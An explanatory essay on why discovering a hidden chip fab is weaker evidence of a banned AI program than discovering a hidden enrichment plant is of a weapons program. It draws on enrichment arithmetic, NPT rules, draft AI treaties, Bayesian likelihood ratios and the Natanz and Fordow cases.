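# Why finding a chip fab proves less than finding an enrichment plant

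## What the two plants make, and how a discovery counts as evidence

Uranium enrichment plants and chip fabs are both dual-use. Civilian industry needs what they make, but a state might also need it for something other states want to forbid. An enrichment plant prepares uranium for power reactors or for bombs. A fab (short for fabrication plant) makes computer chips, including the processors companies use to train large AI models. Enrichment has been subject to international inspection under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) for half a century, but nothing comparable governs fabs. Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit AI development, though none is in force. People studying how to enforce such a treaty often look to the nuclear precedent, as Baker did in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

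Under that precedent, governments tend to conclude that a state caught with a hidden enrichment plant wants nuclear weapons, or at least the option of them, whatever its officials say about reactor fuel. Whether they should likewise conclude that a state with a hidden fab wants a banned AI program depends on how close each plant's product is to the weapon or the banned program, and on how much such a discovery can prove at all.

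### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. About 99.3% is uranium-238, and 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most reactors need a higher share of uranium-235. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains 3 to 5%, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), which puts the threshold for "highly enriched" at 20%. For bombs, specialists often cite 93% as ideal, according to the physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*.

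Because the isotopes are chemically alike, a plant has to separate them by weight. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. The plant therefore pipes the richer gas forward to the next centrifuge and the poorer gas back to the previous one, through a chain of hundreds or thousands of machines called a cascade. The enriched product leaves at one end and the depleted waste, or "tails", at the other.

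Two quantities describe the job. One is the feed, the amount of uranium that has to go in. If xp, xf and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, feed and tails, then each kilogram of product takes (xp − xt)/(xf − xt) kilograms of feed, simply because no atoms vanish on the way. The other is the effort of sorting, in separative work units (SWU). The standard formula assigns each stream a value per kilogram, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)], and the separative work is the value of what comes out (product plus tails) minus the value of what went in. The result does not depend on the type of machine, which is why analysts can state any plant's capacity in SWU per year and compare it with what a reactor or a bomb needs. Holdren works three cases, each with tails at 0.3%:

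| Step | Feed per kg of product | Separative work per kg of product |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) to reactor fuel (5%) | 11.75 kg | 7.29 SWU |
| Natural uranium (0.7%) to weapons-grade (93%) | 232 kg | 202 SWU |
| Reactor fuel (5%) to weapons-grade (93%) | 19.7 kg | 58.0 SWU |

The bottom row shows a problem for inspectors. A state that holds 19.7 kilograms of reactor fuel has put about 144 SWU into it, which is 71% of the work needed for a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. (NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) gives a similar figure, about 70%.) Reaching 5% takes most of the work of reaching 93% because enrichment consists largely of removing uranium-238, and most of it is removed early. By the time the mixture reaches 5%, fewer than 20 of the original 232 kilograms of natural uranium are left.

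A large power reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year. Enriching that fuel takes 146,000 SWU, or a year's work for roughly 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges. A simple gun-type bomb with 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes about 10,000 SWU, and an implosion design about half that. On Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that fuel one reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for about 15 gun-type bombs a year, or nearly 30 implosion bombs. Baker notes that operators can rearrange centrifuges that make fuel so that they make weapon-usable uranium.

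### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, deals with this overlap through a bargain. Under Article II, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as that use is consistent with the promise. In return, Article III requires these states to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declaration by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and mounting cameras.

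The treaty does not mention enrichment by name, let alone ban it. A fuel plant under safeguards is compatible with the treaty even though its centrifuges could serve a bomb program. Inspectors follow the uranium, partly because it is rare and radioactive and so relatively easy to track. They also follow it because, in Baker's account, getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and designing and assembling the weapon is simple by comparison.

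### From wafer to AI chip

A firm such as Nvidia designs the circuit, and the layout then goes onto a set of photomasks, plates that work like custom stencils. The fab coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, and etches away the material that the developed pattern leaves exposed. It repeats the cycle with other masks, adding and shaping layers over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries many copies of the circuit, each called a die once it is cut out. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) describe the process at length in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, and two of its features matter for judging what a discovered fab proves.

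A chip's design is on the masks, not in the machinery. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that fabs make AI chips and consumer graphics cards using similar processes and the same equipment and materials. A visitor who saw only the tools would learn what kinds of chip the fab could print, but might learn nothing about which one it was printing.

The other feature is the process generation, or "node", which limits how good the chips can be. Names like "7 nanometre" and "3 nanometre" once referred to a physical length but now label generations, as 4G and 5G do, with each new generation packing more transistors into the same area. The node is a loose limit because better design can also improve chips. Nvidia has estimated that over a decade, smaller transistors made its chips 2.5 times better at running AI models, while changes in chip architecture made them 400 times better. A fab also loses some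 chips to defects, and can lose many on a new process. The yield, or share of chips that work, was reportedly 10 to 20% when Samsung started making 3-nanometre chips, against 60 to 80% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Knowing how many wafers enter a fab therefore gives only a rough idea of how many usable chips leave it.

A finished logic die, the part that does the computing, is not yet an AI chip. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply data fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging to join the pieces. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the logic die and the memory stacks lie side by side on a thin slab of silicon, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI computing power, combines one processor die with a handful of memory stacks. Packaging typically happens at a different site from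 the fab, and separate producers make the memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, lists only three firms that make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

So the logic fab, though famous, accounts for only a small part of the cost of an AI chip's components. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 logic dies took 13 to 14% of spending on those components, while memory took 63%. It also found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. HBM stacks and CoWoS packaging lines are therefore much stronger evidence of AI chip production than a logic fab is.

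### The distance from component to violation

Even a finished AI chip breaks no limit on AI while it sits unused. Someone has to mount it on a board, put the boards into servers (typically four to eight to a server), and install the servers in a data center with power, cooling and fast networking. Engineers then have to prepare data and code and carry out a training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take large-scale use to mean thousands of AI chips working for multiple months. Proposed treaties mostly target these later steps. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists large-scale AI training among its prohibited activities and would place monitors at data centers. A fab makes only the components for a covert AI program (a secret effort to train or develop AI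 in breach of a treaty), which also needs a data center, engineers and a training run.

Both plants make only an ingredient, but weapons-grade uranium is closer to the prohibited end product than a logic die is. Holdren reports estimates that a state such as Iran would need between a month and a year to turn the material into weapons once it had it. Highly enriched uranium also has few other uses. The U.S. Department of Energy lists naval reactors and some research reactors besides weapons, while a logic die can go into almost anything with a processor.

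A better version of the reply starts with Grunewald and Phenicie's point that advanced AI requires tens of thousands of AI chips. If a treaty tracked every chip sold, a cheating state would have few places to get them. It might well want its own fab, and would certainly want to hide it. This seems right, and it means a hidden fab is the sort of thing we would expect to find if a state were cheating. But it remains open how often we would also find one when a state was not cheating.

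### The likelihood ratio

The comparison has a name and a little arithmetic. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. To update a belief, multiply the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried out this rule on warnings of war. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2, and a report of troop movements doubles the odds of war.

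A household example shows how widely ratios can differ. Suppose one home in four on a street has a dog, so the odds that a given house has a dog are 1 to 3 before any evidence. A caller notices a dog lead hanging by the door. If 80% of dog owners keep a lead in view and only 4% of other people do, the ratio is 0.80/0.04 = 20. The odds become 20 to 3, or a probability of about 87%. If the caller had instead noticed a fenced garden, and 60% of dog owners and 50% of other people have a fence, the ratio would be 1.2 and the probability would rise only from 25% to 29%. The fence is weak evidence of a dog because people without dogs are nearly as likely to have a fence.

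The starting odds also matter. On a street where only one home in a hundred has a dog, seeing the same lead by the door raises the probability of a dog to about 17%, so the home still probably doesn't have one.

Evidence that every competing explanation predicts equally well cannot help choose between them, however much of it there is. Intelligence analysts know this point mainly through Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which grew out of articles written inside the CIA. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer argues that analysts tend to pick a favourite explanation, gather whatever is consistent with it, and feel increasingly well supported, even though most of what they gather is equally consistent with explanations they never examined. He compares such evidence to a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence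 about which illness it is.

The ratio also depends on which innocent explanation the analyst uses, because "the state is not cheating" covers several, and some make the evidence much less surprising than others do. Zlotnick gives the case of a great power that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then, the realistic alternative to invasion is heavy pressure that stops short of it. A state applying pressure would also move troops, so the ratio is about 1. The troops look like strong evidence of invasion only when compared with a quiet peace, which nobody still believes in. Similarly, an analyst who has found a hidden fab should compare the banned AI program with the most plausible innocent account of why this government would build such a fab and hide it, because the find will look damning if the alternative is a government with nothing to hide.

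### Three claims that a discovery might support

Heuer's fever example also shows that evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for another. People who argue about a discovered plant often treat three claims as one: that the plant exists, that it breaks a rule, and that it serves a forbidden program.

Establishing that a plant exists means detecting it, which can be hard. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) reviews studies of environmental sampling that found gas-centrifuge plants the hardest nuclear sites to detect from afar. But finding a plant is separate from interpreting it, so a site that took ten years to locate is no more incriminating for that reason than one found in a week.

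Whether the plant breaks a rule depends on the treaty. A state breaks a declaration rule by failing to report a facility, whatever the facility is for. It breaks a purpose rule only if the facility or activity serves a forbidden end. The NPT system contains both, because the safeguards that Article III requires rest on declarations, while Article II concerns weapons themselves. A plant kept secret is a hidden facility, but it is undeclared only if a treaty obliged its owner to report it. Baker and colleagues draw a related line between procedural and substantive violations. They add that the line can blur in practice, since a state that refuses to cooperate with inspectors invites the presumption that it is hiding a substantive violation.

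Governments care most about whether a plant serves a forbidden program, and neither the plant's existence nor a failure to declare it establishes that. A state can fail to declare a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel. It can also declare a plant, admit the inspectors, and divert the product later. Each of the three claims has its own rival explanations, so one discovery has a different likelihood ratio for each. Clear photographs of production lines inside an unreported fab might settle that the fab exists and, under a treaty that required states to report fabs, that its owner broke the declaration rule. But they might do little to change the odds that any of its chips were bound for a banned training run.

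## Reading the treaty: is a hidden fab itself a violation?

The rule a fab might break determines what an analyst with such photographs still has to prove. Under a declaration rule, the analyst need only also show that the fab belongs to a class the treaty covers and that the state left it out of its reports. Under a purpose rule, the analyst must show what the chips are for, and most of that evidence lies outside the fab, in orders, shipments and data centers. Nuclear and chemical treaties have used both kinds of rule for decades, and people drafting AI agreements have borrowed freely from those treaties.

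### What would show a nuclear purpose

Article II of the NPT forbids members without nuclear weapons to "manufacture" them, but the treaty does not define the word, which could cover every step from mining ore onward or only the last few. When the US Senate considered the treaty in July 1968, William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Foreign Relations Committee an interpretation that specialists still cite. He declined to offer a complete definition, but said that facts indicating that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive device would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype would count, and so would making components that could only be relevant to such a device. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful program would not count, as long as the state kept both under the safeguards that Article III requires.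 Foster added that safeguards would help allay suspicion but would not settle whether an activity was lawful.

On this reading, a secret enrichment plant does not automatically violate Article II, but it fails Foster's condition for acceptable enrichment. Once the plant handles uranium, the state has also kept nuclear material away from inspectors, which falls under Article III. The missing declaration is therefore a breach in itself, and it also removes the usual reassurance about the plant's purpose.

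Foster's test helps much less with a fab, because hardly anything inside one is relevant only to a banned training run. Even a set of masks for an AI chip is consistent with lawful use, since the main proposals for AI treaties let states keep running AI chips in data centers that inspectors can monitor. Failing to report a fab also doesn't cost it any protection, unless a treaty has first set up fab inspections and treats accepting them as the sign that a fab is peaceful.

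### Whether to judge actions or intentions

Some specialists think purpose is the wrong thing to look for even in the nuclear case. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this argument in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (2009). He argued that the IAEA attaches importance to a state's intentions even though its investigators do not, and could not, assess them. In his view, debates about enforcement then become unresolvable disputes over ambiguous activities, which makes decisive action less likely and the system less credible as a deterrent. Acton thinks governments should ask what a state did rather than why it did it.

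In Arms Control Wonk's *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), he explained that he had found the idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The plan would have outlawed any national or private effort to mine uranium or build a separation plant, whatever its purpose: "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." The report accepted that inspecting all of a country's industry would be an unbearable burden, and that camouflage might hide a single site. But it argued that getting from mine to bomb took so many large and unusual undertakings that nobody could hide the whole effort, and that the mere existence of such an effort would be an unmistakable warning.

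This seems right for uranium in 1946. But outlawing an operation regardless of motive does little harm only if almost nobody has an innocent reason to carry it out, or if an international body will do the innocent part for everyone. Neither is true of chipmaking. A treaty that made it illegal to build a fab would block chips for phones and cars as well as AI, so no state would sign it. Negotiators could copy at most the milder version of the 1946 plan, in which building a fab is legal but failing to report it is a violation.

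Purpose arguably also matters when governments decide how to respond to a breach. In 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists at a state laboratory had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier without reporting it. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. The following year it did make that finding against Iran, over a far larger set of concealed activities. Both countries had committed the same kind of act, failing to report enrichment, and the cases differed largely in what each suggested about the country's aims. An advocate of Acton's view might call the difference in treatment the inconsistency he warned about, but a rule that obliged governments to treat a fraction of a gram like a large hidden program would soon lose their support.

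In *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009), Acton urged NPT members to agree that any future non-compliance with safeguards would violate Article III, and that they would assume the most serious deliberate cases also violated Article II. Nobody would have to prove that the state wanted a bomb, but someone would still have to judge which breaches were serious and deliberate. That is easier than proving what the state wanted, but it takes more than recording what happened.

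### The chemical test of types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals by purpose because many that can be used in weapons also have civilian uses. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes, but can be converted into mustard gas in one chemical step. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose.

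The condition partly answers Acton, because it lets inspectors check a claimed purpose against the contents of a tank. A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks can justify holding a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

Separately from the ban, states must report plants that make listed chemicals above set amounts, such as one tonne a year for thiodiglycol and 30 tonnes for phosgene. If a company made 40 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics and its government never reported the plant, the government would be in breach of its duty to declare, even though no one had made a chemical weapon.

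A similar test might work for chips. "Types" would mean the kind of chip the fab makes, and "quantities" would mean whether the state's declared data centers and other lawful customers could absorb the output. If a fab had made 50,000 AI chips and the declared data centers had received 10,000, the state would have to account for the other 40,000. The test would be harder to apply than it is for chemicals, because a fab can switch designs from one month to the next, whereas a chemist can identify phosgene from a sample. It also requires output figures, which someone who has only just discovered a fab won't have.

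### What the AI proposals require of fabs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed treaty text. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. It would also require states to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared, monitored facilities.

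Under Article VI, which covers production, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of all plants it determines to be "producing or potentially producing" AI chips, starting with fabrication and continuing through memory, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible or not in place, AI chip production must stop. An unreported fab that makes AI chips therefore breaches the article, because it is producing them without monitoring.

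An unreported fab that makes something else is a harder case. Article V gives states 120 days to submit a register of their chip clusters, but Article VI doesn't require a matching register of fabs. It leaves the technical body to decide which plants to monitor, and the body cannot decide about a plant it doesn't know exists. "Potentially producing" might cover any modern logic fab, since the same equipment makes AI chips and consumer graphics cards, or it might cover only plants with some sign of AI work. The MIRI draft leaves the definition to an annex that nobody has written. Its examples of Article VI violations that a whistleblower might report include new AI chips diverted from monitoring or made without required security features, but not a fab missing from a list.

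A hidden fab might indirectly violate other articles. Under Article X, states promise not to use deliberate concealment that impedes monitoring by satellites and other national intelligence methods. Building a fab under camouflage could well break that promise, whatever the fab made, while operating one unannounced in an ordinary industrial park probably would not. Article VI requires the consent of the agreement's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, before anyone transfers equipment for making AI chips. Secretly buying lithography machines for a fab might therefore be a breach. Article VIII restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, so a secret plant that was developing a new process could violate it before selling anything. In each case, the analyst would need to know more than that the fab exists and that nobody reported it.

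These rules bind only states that join the treaty. Article I would allow members to have technology that is risky without supervision, including the capacity to make AI chips, only under supervision, and would deny it to everyone else. A non-member's hidden fab might therefore alarm members and lead them to act, but it would not count as undeclared.

*Plan A* is simpler on this question. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released it in July 2026 as a scenario running to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centers that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, describes auditors in the chip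 factories who check that chips go only to licensed customers. Factories that produce AI chips must register with the government and submit to inspection, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so failing to register one is a plain breach.

A hidden fab would also be a grave violation. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a cheat using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate treats the hidden chips as a fixed stock. A secret fab would add to it every month, so the cheat would need less time.

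As described, Plan A's registration rule does not cover fabs that make chips for ordinary electronics. Its designers estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather secretly. If consumer production were on course to roughly double from its present level, they suggest capping it or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI. Until then, a state that hid a phone-chip fab would not violate the plan.

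A third approach would limit only large training runs. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty in 2023 whose main provision is a global cap on the computing used to develop an AI system. Under a cap alone, a training run that exceeds the limit is a violation, but a fab is not, even if it is enormous and secret. By the arithmetic in the MIRI draft, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 would need about 12 days. A state that had secretly kept back 1,000 imported chips could therefore break a cap at that level without owning a fab. Inspectors enforcing the cap would still want to investigate a secret fab, because it could be a source of unrecorded chips.

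| Proposal | Unreported fab making AI chips | Unreported fab making other chips |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Breach, because production must stop where there is no monitoring | Unclear; depends on an unwritten annex and on how the state hid and equipped the fab |
| Plan A, from the AI Futures Project | Breach of the duty to register | No breach |
| Cap on training runs alone | No breach until someone exceeds the cap | No breach |

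### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have not adopted any of these rules. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council's statement used "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

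In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that will work. Britain wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on November 30, with headings such as human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. None of these commitments or plans requires states to report fabs. A state that hid one in December 2026 would not violate any AI agreement, although it might break export-control laws or supplier contracts.

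### Whether a duty to declare fabs would be enough

Negotiators could write a rule that every state must declare its fabs, which would make a hidden fab a violation by definition. The accused government could not then defend itself by saying the fab makes chips for cars and phones. The rule would also give honest states a reason to report their fabs, which would make an unreported one somewhat more suspicious than it is today. But the other governments would still have to decide how to respond, and for that they would need to know how serious the breach was.

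Under the MIRI draft, purpose matters again at this stage. A state accused of a breach has five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. But to justify a protective action under Article XII, a state needs credible evidence of activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence, and a breach of Article VI does not by itself meet that standard. The draft does contain a presumption of the kind Acton wanted for the worst safeguards cases: unauthorized AI development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. The draft makes no such assumption about a fab.

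Negotiators could extend the presumption to undeclared fabs. This would shift the burden of explanation onto the accused state, which is useful when that state holds all the documents, but it wouldn't make the presumed fact more likely. If most undeclared fabs were making ordinary or military chips, the presumption would usually be wrong, and it could still lead to bombing, which Article XII lists among the remedies. It would therefore be safer to use the presumption to demand access to undeclared fabs than to justify force against them.

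The drafters would also have to decide which fabs states must declare. The MIRI draft defines "advanced" chips as those made at the 28-nanometre node or better. There is some reason to set the line that low, since Google's first AI processor, which went into its data centers in 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip. But factories at that node also supply makers of cars and household electronics. If states had to declare every fab that makes advanced chips, a breach would be easy to prove but would be weak evidence of AI chip production. A breach would be much stronger evidence if states had to declare only factories that make AI chips, as in Plan A, but the analyst would first have to establish what the fab was making, which is most of the difficulty of a purpose rule.

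One way to soften the choice is to set different thresholds for different risks, as the chemical convention does. A treaty might require states to report logic fabs only above a certain node and monthly output, but to report every plant that makes high-bandwidth memory or does advanced packaging, since AI chips take up most of the output of both. An unreported packaging line would then be more serious than an unreported logic fab, as it probably should be. Any such scheme would need revising as the technology changed, and governments could quarrel over each revision. Dave Friedman makes a related objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He points out that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the classification rules and the bodies that settle disputes, although the plan's supporters call it "trustless", meaning that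 neither side has to rely on the other's good faith.

States may well not accept the duty. Astral Codex Ten argues that the burden would be modest, much like the registration and inspection that American factories already undergo to make controlled medicines such as Xanax. On the blog's rough estimate, chipmaking would move from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. That is a fair answer to people who fear a surveillance state, but it should reassure a defense ministry less, because a drug company admits its own government's inspectors, while a fab under either plan would admit a rival's. A fab's production methods are valuable secrets, and some of its customers may be building missiles or radar. According to Friedman, Plan A's parties would have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying, among other things.

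The MIRI draft offers a bargain like the NPT's: members may keep making and using AI chips under monitoring, while exporters would refuse outsiders by default. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Governments might demand further concessions before signing, such as an exemption for fabs that supply their armed forces. With that exemption, a state caught with a hidden fab could claim that it made military chips and never had to be declared, and analysts would again have to determine what the fab was for.

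## Judging an undeclared enrichment plant

An analyst who finds a secret enrichment plant can check the owner's explanation with arithmetic. Power reactors use almost all the enriched uranium that civilian industry buys, and engineers know roughly how much a reactor needs each year. If a government says that a plant will make reactor fuel, the analyst can estimate the plant's capacity in SWU and see whether it could keep a reactor running. Iran built two large plants in secret, and this check settled much more about the one at Fordow than about the one at Natanz.

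### Natanz, big enough for either purpose

In August 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a nuclear site near Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited in February 2003 and reported 160 finished centrifuges, with another 1,000 under construction. The underground halls had room for about 50,000.

Natanz's capacity depended on the IR-1, Iran's first centrifuge model. Outside estimates of its output ranged from 1.4 to 3 SWU a year each, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so a full Natanz would have supplied between 70,000 and 150,000 SWU a year. By Holdren's figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, and Iran was building one that size at Bushehr. On paper, then, Natanz could have met between half and all of Bushehr's needs.

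A plant far too small to fuel a reactor probably has some other purpose, but one large enough doesn't have to be civilian, because on Holdren's figures any plant that could fuel a reactor could also supply a weapons program. Suspicion of Natanz therefore had to rest on something other than its size.

Under the rules that applied to Iran at the time, it did not have to report a new plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material. Building Natanz in secret was therefore not itself a breach, and the plant did not yet count as undeclared. In 2003, however, Iran admitted that it had imported uranium from China in 1991 and had used some of it to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. It had been obliged to report both the import and the tests, but had not done so.

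Another consideration was that Iran had bought centrifuge designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. A buyer with peaceful aims might have done the same, since the United States had spent years persuading legitimate suppliers to turn Iran away. But the network had also given Iran a document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in bomb cores but not in power reactors. Iran said it had never asked for the document.

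Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz in 2003. The IAEA's later analysis mostly supported Iran's explanation that they came from contaminated second-hand parts from its supplier. Although the particles at first looked like proof that Iran had secretly made highly enriched uranium, they were better evidence of where its centrifuges came from than of what Iran had done with them.

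Finally, Natanz had no obvious customer. Russia was building the Bushehr reactor and had agreed to supply its fuel, and it delivered the first load before the reactor started up. Iran replied that it couldn't rely on foreign suppliers. It had invested in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and had never received any uranium from it. This is a reasonable argument for enriching at home. RSIS (2026) notes that Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and that since the invasion of Ukraine several countries have considered enriching their own uranium as insurance. But wanting insurance doesn't by itself explain hiding a plant.

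Someone who believed the fuel explanation could answer each of these points, but they would have to accept all the answers at once. The document on hemispheres was also much harder to explain away than the rest.

### Fordow and the size test

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later President Barack Obama announced in Pittsburgh, beside the leaders of Britain and France, that Western intelligence had already found it. The plant was inside a mountain near Qom, in tunnels that had belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* describes two halls with space for eight cascades each, or about 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges in all.

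Obama said of Fordow that "the size and configuration of this facility is inconsistent with a peaceful program." Iran answered that the plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5%, that it was a backup in case someone bombed Natanz, and that Iran had reported it earlier than the rules required. The IAEA disputed the last point. In 2003 Iran had accepted a stricter rule, under which a state reports a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old six-month rule, but the IAEA held that a state cannot drop the stricter rule on its own. The IAEA therefore considered Fordow an undeclared facility, whereas on Iran's reading the plant had been hidden but did not yet have to be declared.

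The claim about size is easier to check. Barzashka's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* uses IAEA data from Natanz to estimate that an IR-1 centrifuge achieved about 0.44 SWU a year, which would give Fordow a capacity of about 1,320 SWU a year. (At that rate, even a full Natanz would have met only 15% of Bushehr's needs, although nobody outside Iran could have known this in 2002.) A round figure of one SWU per centrifuge per year would give Fordow 3,000, which is too high. The table shows how long Fordow would have taken to do various jobs at each capacity, using Holdren's figures for the reactor and the weapons-grade uranium.

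| Job | Work needed | Time at 3,000 SWU a year | Time at 1,320 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's fuel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor | 146,000 SWU | 49 years | 111 years |
| 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, from natural uranium | 5,050 SWU | 1.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, from 5% reactor fuel | 1,450 SWU | 6 months | 13 months |
| 120 kg of 20% uranium for a research reactor, from natural uranium | 4,600 SWU | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |

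Fordow was far too small to fuel a power reactor. It would have needed decades to produce what a reactor uses in a year. Some estimates put a large reactor's needs nearer 100,000 SWU, which shortens the times in the top row to 33 and 76 years but doesn't change the conclusion. As a backup, Fordow could have preserved Iran's ability to enrich uranium if Natanz were destroyed, but it could not have kept Bushehr running.

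It is less clear that Fordow was the right size for weapons. According to Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009), the United States said the plant could enrich enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Iran Watch estimated that at the rate Iran's centrifuges were then working, one bomb would take two years and an arsenal of five would take ten. Each centrifuge would have had to work four times as fast to match the American figure. Barzashka and her co-author Ivan Oelrich argued that the plant was not a good size for either purpose. They suggested that it might be one of several that Iran was planning.

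Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, disputed the claim that Fordow was too small for weapons. They pointed out that the claim seemed to rest mainly on an estimate that the centrifuges would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. A government that had waited two decades for a weapon might well accept another year.

How quickly and secretly Iran could have made bomb material at the plant depends on what it would have fed in. If it had started from reactor fuel, 3,000 SWU a year would have been enough to make about two bombs' worth annually, which is in line with the American claim. But Iran would have had to take about 490 kilograms of enriched uranium from Natanz for each bomb, and inspectors were counting the uranium there. If it had started from natural uranium, the work might have stayed secret for longer, but it would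 have taken longer.

These objections weaken the case that Fordow was an efficient bomb plant, but they do little to support the fuel explanation, which fits the plant's size far worse. Fordow was too small by a factor of 50 to 100 for a state that wanted fuel, but by a factor of two to four at worst for one that wanted a bomb a year, and it may have been large enough for that.

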